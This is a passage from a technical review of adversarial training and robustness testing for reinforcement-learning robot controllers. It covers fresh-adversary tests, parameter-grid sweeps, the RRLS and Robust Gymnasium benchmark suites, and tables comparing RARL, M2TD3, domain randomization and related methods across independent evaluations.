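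KataGo's network of May 2024 was the newest they attacked. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the known attack's success from 70 to 24 per cent. That figure comes from 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance to an attack developed against a different program. The vision transformer had resisted the old attacker even better, but a new attacker then beat it.

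These win rates show that a policy can beat every earlier adversary, even nine rounds of them, and still have a weakness that a new adversary can find with little compute. They don't predict how robot policies will fare, because a Go attacker may play any legal move, whereas an adversary limited to 5 N of force may have no devastating attack to find.

### Step 4: sweep the physical parameters over a grid

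New adversaries can apply only the perturbations their controls allow, so the next step is to change the physics directly. The tester picks several values for each physical constant and runs the frozen protagonist in every combination. This constructed example compares a policy that runs fast with one that runs carefully. Each cell gives the fast policy's return first.

| | Low friction | Normal friction | High friction |
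| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light torso | 2,600 / 2,200 | 3,400 / 2,600 | 3,300 / 2,600 |
| Normal torso | 2,200 / 2,100 | 3,600 / 2,700 | 3,400 / 2,600 |
| Heavy torso | **500 / 1,800** | 3,000 / 2,400 | 3,200 / 2,600 |

The fast policy has a higher return than the careful policy in eight of the nine cells. Its nominal return (3,600 against 2,700) and mean return (2,800 against 2,400) are also higher, but its return in its worst cell is far lower (500 against 1,800). A robot that will often carry loads over wet floors needs the careful policy.

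The fast policy's failure appears only when a heavy torso is combined with low friction, so changing one constant at a time would have missed it. With normal friction, the fast policy's return never falls below 3,000 at any mass, and with a normal torso it never falls below 2,200 at any friction. The careful policy's lowest return in those five cells is 2,100, so even the worst case seems to favor the fast policy.

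The mean also weights all nine cells equally, as if they were equally likely. If the heavy, slippery cell accounts for more than 32 per cent of cases and the rest are split evenly among the other eight, the careful policy has the higher mean.

Grids grow quickly as constants are added. Ten values for each of three constants make 1,000 cells, and five constants would make 100,000. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) describes an alternative, in which an optimizer searches for the worst constants during training. It also includes a version with a plain grid search, to check whether the optimizer finds constants that are bad enough. A tester could run both searches on a frozen policy.

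The lowest of many noisy averages also tends to underestimate the true return in its cell. Suppose the true return is 3,000 in all 1,000 cells, single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 500, and each cell gets five episodes. The lowest average will then be about 2,280 by chance alone. Re-estimating the few lowest cells with new episodes corrects for this.

Even a fine grid can't reveal failures under constants it leaves out, or under conditions that change during an episode. If the protagonist trained on the same range of constants, as in the M2TD3 experiments, the grid measures only how well training worked over that range.

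### Steps 5 and 6: run the held-out set and report the results

The held-out set should contain disturbances not used for training or for choosing the settings, preferably including some of a different kind, such as delayed commands. The tester should list these disturbances before training starts and test the trained policy on them once. If a bad result leads to new settings, the next version needs a new held-out set.

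Vinitsky and colleagues' held-out tests gave some parts high friction and others low friction. These mixtures were new, because the validation set used for tuning multiplied the friction of every part by the same number, but the tuning had covered every individual friction value.

A full report gives the nominal return, the mean return, the return in the worst cell, and the lowest return against fresh adversaries. The mean alone can mislead on real benchmarks too, as the held-out Hopper tests showed. On Ant in *RRLS*, domain randomization averaged 7,501 with a worst case of 20, while M2TD3 averaged 5,577 with a worst case of 2,323. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same pattern under disturbed actions, where a non-robust baseline had a good average but an extreme drop in the worst case. Wu and colleagues'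 robustness curves show only the average over altered environments, so a policy could fail in one of them while its curve kept rising.

Averaging across training runs before looking for the worst cell can hide failures. Suppose two runs each produce a policy that earns a return of 3,000 in every cell except one, where it earns 0, and the failing cell differs between the policies. Each policy's lowest return is 0, but the lowest cell average is 1,500. The heatmaps of Vinitsky and colleagues average ten seeds in each cell, so they can hide failures in this way. Taking each policy's worst cell first avoids the problem.

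### Two public test suites

Researchers long built their own tests, which made results hard to compare. Two public suites now offer ready-made tests. Zouitine and colleagues released the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) in 2024, and Gu, Shi and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Robust Gymnasium*, a much broader collection.

| | RRLS | Robust Gymnasium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Six simulated robots | Over 60 tasks in eleven sets, including robot arms, hands and teams of agents |
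| What changes | Up to three masses or frictions, or forces on the body | Observations, rewards, actions, the robot's physics or shape, its surroundings |
| How it changes | Fixed for the episode, or set by an adversary at every step | Random noise, an adversary, a shift in the robot or an outside disturbance, at a chosen frequency |
| Usual score | Worst and average return over a uniform grid | Return in the original (deployment) environment |

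RRLS fits the grid step closely because its code turns a range of constants into a list of test environments. The tester sets how fine the grid is. The ranges are wide. In the larger sets, HalfCheetah's friction runs from 0.1 to 4, and its normal value is 0.4. But training and testing use the same ranges, so a method such as M2TD3 has already trained on the constants in the grid. For a stricter test, a designer could train on the suite's force disturbances and test on its changed constants, or the reverse.

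In RRLS, the default range for Hopper's torso mass is 0.1 to 3. The standard robot has a torso mass of 3.53, so the test grid never includes it and measuring the nominal return requires a separate run. RRLS scores use a scale on which ordinary training gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. In the worst-case test of a humanoid that has to stand up, the difference between 0 and 1 is about 7,300 points of return, but M2TD3's results had a standard deviation of about 24,300, so raw returns are easier to interpret there.

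RRLS can also turn a task into a game against an adversary, which makes it possible to test a policy against a fresh adversary. Zouitine and colleagues used this feature to run protagonists against the adversaries from their own training. They warn that the scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the adversaries had different powers.

Robust Gymnasium is more useful for testing changes to the robot or its surroundings, such as lengthening a robot's torso, moving the table in front of an arm or adding a second arm that gets in the way. Testers can combine several disturbances, though not every task supports all of them. Of the suite's two evaluation modes, only the *post-training* mode, in which disturbances first appear in testing, measures robustness to unseen disturbances. Gu and colleagues used this mode to test ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah with random noise in the observations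 or actions. Returns fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when training had not included it. They evaluated the robust algorithms in the other mode, with disturbances in both training and testing, so those results don't measure robustness to unseen disturbances.

One of the suite's adversaries is a large language model that receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returns a false state. It lowered PPO's return on Ant more than uniform noise did. However, it can't replace a newly trained adversary, because it wasn't trained against the particular protagonist being tested.

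The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both suites as new and not widely used. Andam and colleagues have since released advrl, a library that combines robust training methods with learned attacks for large-scale testing. It covers attacks on observations, so testing against changed dynamics would still require RRLS, Robust Gymnasium or custom code.

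## What comparisons and robot tests have found

Most of the gains described so far were reported by teams testing their own methods. These teams choose the baselines and the range of test conditions, and they have little reason to tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Independent tests are rarer, and their results are often less favorable.

### Results on the public suites

Zouitine and colleagues used RRLS to compare five methods developed by other researchers. All five used TD3 and trained for five million steps with ten seeds. Each robot had three uncertain constants. In each cell, the first number is the score for the worst combination of constants and the second is the average score over all combinations. Scores are scaled so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1.

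| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid standing up | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomization | 0.06 / 1.65 | 1.07 / 2.31 | 0.86 / 2.08 | 0.04 / 1.15 | 0.57 / 1.22 |
| M2TD3 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| RARL | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.13 / −1.30 | 0.50 / −0.99 | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.12 / −0.35 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 / 0.44 | −0.10 / −0.58 | −0.31 / −0.85 | −2.22 / −0.83 | −0.04 / −1.08 |

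Domain randomization performs best on average on all five robots. M2TD3 does better than domain randomization in the worst case on four, but the results vary so much between seeds that only its lead on Ant is clear. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, its lead on Walker is a little under two standard errors, and its leads on Hopper and the humanoid are well under one.

RARL improved the worst case over ordinary training on every robot, but it lowered the average on three. It beat domain randomization in the worst case only on Ant and the humanoid, and the humanoid result is mostly noise. Zouitine and colleagues write that RARL also won on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but their figures show domain randomization ahead on all three. Their version of RARL probably also differed from the one Pinto and colleagues tested, because the suite's code for it lets the adversary change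 the physical constants during the episode instead of pushing on the body.

NR-MDP is the only adversarial method in the table that never trained on changed constants, and it did worse than ordinary training in the worst case on all five robots. Tessler and colleagues found the opposite on most of their robots, but they tested milder changes and used DDPG as the baseline. Both differences may matter. Ant's torso mass in RRLS goes up to nine times its normal value, while an NR-MDP adversary with $\alpha=0.1$ can imitate a body at most 25 per cent heavier when the protagonist uses full force. TD3 is also a stronger learner than DDPG, so an adversary has less room to help by improving exploration.

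A method without a learned adversary did even better in the worst case. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* searches for the worst fixed constants, and its grid-search version had 2.04 times M2TD3's normalized worst-case score on average, over ten seeds, though the method struggled on Ant. The method's own developers reported this figure, but it suggests that training doesn't need an adversary that reacts at every step when the test holds the constants fixed.

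Gu and colleagues tested neither RARL nor domain randomization in the second suite, Robust Gymnasium, so their results don't show whether training against adversaries works better than domain randomization. The closest method they tested was ATLA, which trains a policy against a learned adversary that falsifies the robot's observations. On two robot-arm tasks, ATLA was less robust than RSC, a method that generates additional training data as it learns. In one task, the distance to a door and the height of its handle changed together, and in the other, an object to be lifted changed position and color together. ATLA's adversary couldn't move the door or the object, so it couldn't prepare the policy for those changes.

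In a test from the same suite, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the actions of a walker learning with PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits. The walker did better with the noise than without it, which supports the idea that disturbances can help training even if nobody optimizes them.

### Masses and forces on two pendulums

Lee and Lee tested several older methods alongside their own CoDRA, in a comparison that includes both domain randomization and random pushes. The table shows average costs on the single pendulum over 20 seeds, where lower is better.

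| Training | Undisturbed | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Domain randomization over masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |

Training with domain randomization covered every mass in the test, and it performed best when masses changed. It performed worst of the four methods under an applied force, which its training had not included. RARL was trained with forces of up to 2.5, but when tested with a force of 6 it was barely better than ordinary training, and it was slightly worse when masses changed. So training on one kind of disturbance did not help with the other.

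Training with random pushes worked badly on this pendulum, but the comparison was uneven. The random pushes were drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, so about 40 per cent of them exceeded the limit on the RARL adversary's pushes.

On the double pendulum, only about one random push in ten exceeded the adversary's limit of 5. Training with random pushes performed better than RARL and domain randomization in at least eight of the nine combinations of link masses, even though domain randomization had trained on all of those masses. RARL's learned adversary had the advantage only under the strongest constant forces.

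The quadrotor test by Kim and Sreenath is one of the few in which neither domain randomization nor RARL training included the test conditions. The quadrotor crashed more often with RARL, but the test had so few episodes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Controllers with built-in guarantees

*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) compares RARL with controllers that provably stay stable. The paper's method lets a neural network propose an action, then changes the action if it could let the system become unstable.

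The system has to fit the form

$$\dot x = Ax+Bu+Gw,\qquad \lVert w\rVert\le\lVert Cx+Du\rVert$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $w$ an unknown disturbance, and the designer knows all five matrices. Standard software for robust control supplies an energy-like function $V(x)=x^{\top}Px$. An action is safe in a given state if $V$ shrinks at a chosen rate under every allowed disturbance. A final layer of the network replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

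Suppose the state is a single number $x$ with $\dot x=x+u+w$ and $|w|\le 0.5|x|$. Let $V=x^2$, and require $\dot V\le -V$. At $x=1$ the worst disturbance is 0.5, so the condition is $2(1+u+0.5)\le -1$, or $u\le -2$. The layer leaves a network output of −3 unchanged but changes −1.5 to −2. The network can be trained through this layer, so it learns to perform well within the limits.

Donti and colleagues tested five systems with 50 episodes each, using a disturbance optimized separately against each controller. These are the resulting losses.

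| System | PPO | RARL | Robust linear controller | PPO with the safety layer | Planner with the safety layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random system, $D=0$ | unstable | unstable | 1009 | 2321 | 1111 |
| Random system, $D\ne 0$ | unstable | unstable | 1900 | 1669 | 1855 |
| Cart-pole | 172.1 | 41.2 | 42.2 | 16.3 | 50.0 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 137.6 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Microgrid | unstable | 2.17 | 0.99 | 8.91 | 7.68 |

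The paper concludes that RARL and the non-robust controllers either became unstable or had much larger losses than the controllers with guarantees. This is true for the two random systems, but it understates how well RARL did on the others. On the cart-pole and the quadrotor, RARL did slightly better than the robust linear controller, which has a guarantee, though PPO with the safety layer had less than half of RARL's loss. On the microgrid, a small power network, RARL had about a quarter of the loss of either controller with the safety layer, but the robust linear controller had a lower loss than all three.

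RARL also improved on plain PPO in the three systems where it stayed stable, but nobody could have predicted which three. It often became unstable during training as well, while the controllers with the safety layer never did, which matters when training on a real machine.

The guarantee requires the designer to have a nearly linear model and a valid bound on its errors. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, Donti and colleagues had to start every episode close to the balanced position, because their bound holds only there. RARL doesn't need such a model, which isn't available for a walker whose feet strike the ground.

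### A linear adversary that beat the critic's gradient

In 2021 a team mostly at Amazon tested whether the adversary needs to be sophisticated. Their workshop paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, adds an adversary to SAC that slightly shifts the next state in the critic's target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q\big(s'+\delta(s,a),\,a'\big)\right],\qquad \lVert\delta(s,a)\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

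The team compared two ways of choosing $\delta$. One moves the state in the direction that lowers the critic's value estimate fastest. The other trains a linear rule, in which each part of $\delta$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and the action. For the hopper, with 11 state numbers and 3 motors, this rule has 154 weights, not counting any constant terms. To reduce cycling, the team used two adversaries and drew one for each training episode, an idea from Vinitsky and colleagues.

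They then multiplied body mass or friction by a constant and measured the return over the whole range, with ten seeds per method. The linear adversary improved the return more consistently than the gradient version or plain random noise. It helped on Hopper, Walker2D and Ant, with almost no loss of return in the undisturbed simulator. It gave no gain on HalfCheetah or a humanoid at any $\varepsilon$ they tried.

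The team suspects that the critic's slope often points to states where the critic is wrong instead of states that are bad for the robot. This is plausible because the linear rule is also meant to lower the critic's estimate, but it uses the same few weights in every state, so it can't exploit an error that occurs in only one place. The same concern applies to AR-DDPG and M2TD3, whose adversaries also learn from a critic's slope, although neither method recomputes the disturbance from that slope at every state.

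The adversary was also very weak. Its $\varepsilon$ was $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, on a scale where each state variable has a standard deviation of 1. If a joint's velocity normally changes by a tenth of a standard deviation per step, a shift of 0.0067 has about the same effect as 7 per cent of extra mass, whereas the tests multiplied Ant's mass by up to about 16. The adversary can't have exposed the protagonist to anything like those conditions, so the gains probably come from a smoother critic. The team also compared values of $\varepsilon$ on the same mass and friction tests that it reported, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. It did not compare the method with domain randomization.

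### Repeating the RARL experiment

Virji, Alhosh and Lo tried to reproduce RARL in an undated, student-style report with the same title as the original. They reused Pinto's simulated robots, wrote their own training loop and replaced TRPO with TD3 and PPO. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes without disturbances.

| Algorithm | Inverted pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
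| TD3 | 1000 ± 0 | 4564 ± 234 | 3262 ± 9 |
| TD3 with RARL | 1000 ± 0 | 5122 ± 154 | 3436 ± 5 |
| PPO | 977 ± 100 | 668 ± 111 | 705 ± 260 |
| PPO with RARL | 1000 ± 0 | 686 ± 437 | 1879 ± 969 |

With TD3, training against the adversary raised the return by 12 per cent on HalfCheetah and 5 per cent on Hopper, and the policies also performed better under changed masses and random forces. With PPO, performance under changed masses was better on the pendulum and Hopper and about the same on HalfCheetah.

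The TD3 results agree with the original findings. The PPO results are weaker evidence, because a return of 668 on HalfCheetah is about an eighth of what Pinto and colleagues got from TRPO without an adversary. Virji, Alhosh and Lo attribute the low return to poor tuning. An adversary that improves a policy that has barely learned to run may not help a well-trained one much. Like the original, the replication includes no baseline trained with domain randomization or random pushes.

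Other teams, such as Tanabe and colleagues, have gotten worse results with RARL as a baseline. But they changed the algorithm or the adversary's controls, so their results are stronger evidence that RARL is sensitive to such choices than that the original result was wrong.

### A pendulum in the laboratory

Simulated tests can only approximate the problem that motivates this work. In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) tested a learned adversary on a physical machine. A3C is an actor-critic algorithm that runs several copies of the task at once. Their version, AR-A3C, gives each copy an adversary and updates the policy and its adversary from the same batch of experience, so it needs half as many episodes as RARL.

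The policy had to swing up and balance an aluminum rod 500 mm long and weighing 271 g. The motor was too weak to lift the rod directly, so the policy had to swing it back and forth at least three times first. A second motor on the same axle applied the adversary's torque. During ordinary A3C training, this motor stayed attached but applied no torque, so both policies trained with the same friction.

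Both players trained for 1,500 episodes in simulation. Training then continued on the real machine for about 300 more episodes, until the policy settled. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a policy trained only in simulation would work on the real machine.

Gu, Jia and Choset attached weights of 20, 40, 60 and 80 g to the end of the rod. Without a weight, the A3C and AR-A3C policies did about equally well. As the weight increased, A3C soon failed, while AR-A3C kept a much higher average reward. In another test, the adversary's motor gave the rod a sudden push. AR-A3C recovered quickly, but A3C spun for a long time before it balanced again.

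The heaviest weight adds 30 per cent to the rod's mass. Because it sits at the far end, it raises the pull of gravity around the axle by 59 per cent and the resistance to turning by 89 per cent, assuming that the rod turns about its other end. An adversary acting on the same axle can reproduce these effects, up to the limit of its motor, because the pendulum turns only about that axle. This makes the pendulum an unusually favorable case, since a heavier load on a legged robot changes the forces at every joint and under every foot.

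The experiment doesn't separate the adversary's effect from that of domain randomization, because its only baseline was ordinary A3C, trained without random torques or random weights. Gu, Jia and Choset also don't report how many trials each result represents, so readers can't judge how much chance affected the results.

Researchers have since applied adversarial methods to legged robots. In 2024, Shi and co-authors attacked quadruped controllers and then retrained them, and Long and co-authors trained locomotion controllers with a method based on $H_\infty$ control. The adversary's contribution is harder to isolate on these robots because their controllers are commonly trained with domain randomization already. A clean experiment needs four policies trained for the same number of simulator steps: one with adversarial training, one with domain randomization, one with both, and one with neither.

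A robot comparison also needs enough trials. Distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one with reasonable confidence takes about 20 trials per policy. Distinguishing 90 from 80 per cent takes about 200, which means many falls for an expensive robot. The trials should include policies trained from several seeds, because a single good seed can make either technique look better than it is.

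### The main studies side by side

The table compares each method with the strongest baseline in the same test. "Partly" means the adversary could reproduce small changes of the tested kind, or changes in only some directions.

| Study and method | Training perturbation | Test perturbation | Could the adversary produce it? | Result against the strongest baseline | Seeds | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
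| Pinto and colleagues, RARL | Forces on the body | Mass, friction | Partly | Better than TRPO over most of the range | 50 | Own team |
| Tessler and colleagues, AR-DDPG | Actions | Mass, random actions | Partly | Better than DDPG on most robots; PR-MDP worse on the pendulum | 5 | Own team |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, RAP | Actions | Friction of separate parts | Partly | HalfCheetah +13%, Hopper −2%, Ant −9% | 10 | Own team |
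| Tanabe and colleagues, M2TD3 | Constants | Same constants | Yes | Better worst case than domain randomization on 13 of 19 tasks, worse average on 13 | 10 | Own team |
| Reddi and colleagues, QARL | Forces | Mass, friction and other constants | Partly | 49% above SAC; next best method 20% above | 10 | Own team |
| Liang and colleagues, GRAD | Actions | New action adversary | Yes | Humanoid +17% | 10 | Own team |
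| Wu and colleagues, UACER | Forces | New adversary | Yes | Cheetah +7%, Walker +33%, more on two tasks where rivals often failed | 5 | Own team |
| Kim and Sreenath, RAPO | Constants, next state | Heavier load, longer cable | No | No crashes in 20 episodes, against 12% for domain randomization | 5 in the walking tests | Own team |
| Lee and Lee, CoDRA | Sideways force | Constant force | Yes, up to the limit | About half the cost on the double pendulum at a force of 4; no gain on the single one | 20 | Own team |
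| Lee and Lee, CoDRA | Sideways force | Link masses | Partly | No clear gain on average over random pushes | 20 | Own team |
| *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* | Next state in the critic's target | Mass, friction | Only small changes | Gains on three robots, none on two | 10 | Own team |
| Gu, Jia and Choset, AR-A3C | Torque on a real pendulum | Added weights, a push | Yes, up to the limit | Better than A3C | Not reported | Own team |
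| Zouitine and colleagues, M2TD3 | Constants | Same constants | Yes | Clearly better worst case than domain randomization on Ant only; worse average on all five | 10 | Outside team |
| Zouitine and colleagues, RARL | Probably constants | Same constants | Probably | Worse average than domain randomization on all five; better worst case on Ant | 10 | Outside team |
| Zouitine and colleagues, NR-MDP | Actions | Constants over a wide range | Mostly not | Worse than domain randomization on all five | 10 | Outside team |
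| Donti and colleagues, RARL | Adversarial disturbance | New worst-case disturbance | Probably | Unstable on two systems, behind the best guaranteed controller on three | 50 test episodes | Outside team |
| Virji, Alhosh and Lo, RARL | Forces | Mass, random forces | Partly | Better than or level with TD3 and PPO | 5 for the learning curves | Outside team |

Gains from adversarial training are easiest to find when the adversary could have produced the test perturbation itself. They become less reliable as the test perturbation differs more from what the adversary controlled. RAPO's result is the main exception, but RAPO trained on randomized values of the same physical constants and was then tested outside the training range. That is a smaller change than training against pushes and testing with different masses.

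The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Nearly all the results showing that training with pushes or altered actions prepares a policy for changed masses or friction come from comparisons with ordinary training or other adversarial methods. When the comparison included domain randomization over the tested constants, training with a learned adversary usually gave a lower average return and sometimes a better worst case. That comparison favors domain randomization because its policies were trained on the test conditions. But an engineer who knows which constants are uncertain can also randomize them during training, so this advantage is a fair reason to prefer domain randomization for those constants.

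Several of the clearest cases in which adversarial training brought no gain involve HalfCheetah. The Amazon team's adversary did not help there, and domain randomization did at least as well as M2TD3 on the worst case in the outside test. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot is naturally well balanced, so changes in mass or friction seldom cause a disaster and a cautious policy has little advantage. CoDRA's results on the two pendulums fit this explanation, since it helped only on the one where falls do lasting harm. RAP is an exception because it did best on HalfCheetah, but domain randomization had failed to train properly in that experiment.

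Outside teams found smaller gains than the methods' inventors did, except in the replication of RARL, which had the weakest baselines. It isn't possible to say how much of the difference comes from the inventors' choice of tests, because the table includes only three outside teams, and some of their experiments used different learning algorithms and wider test ranges.
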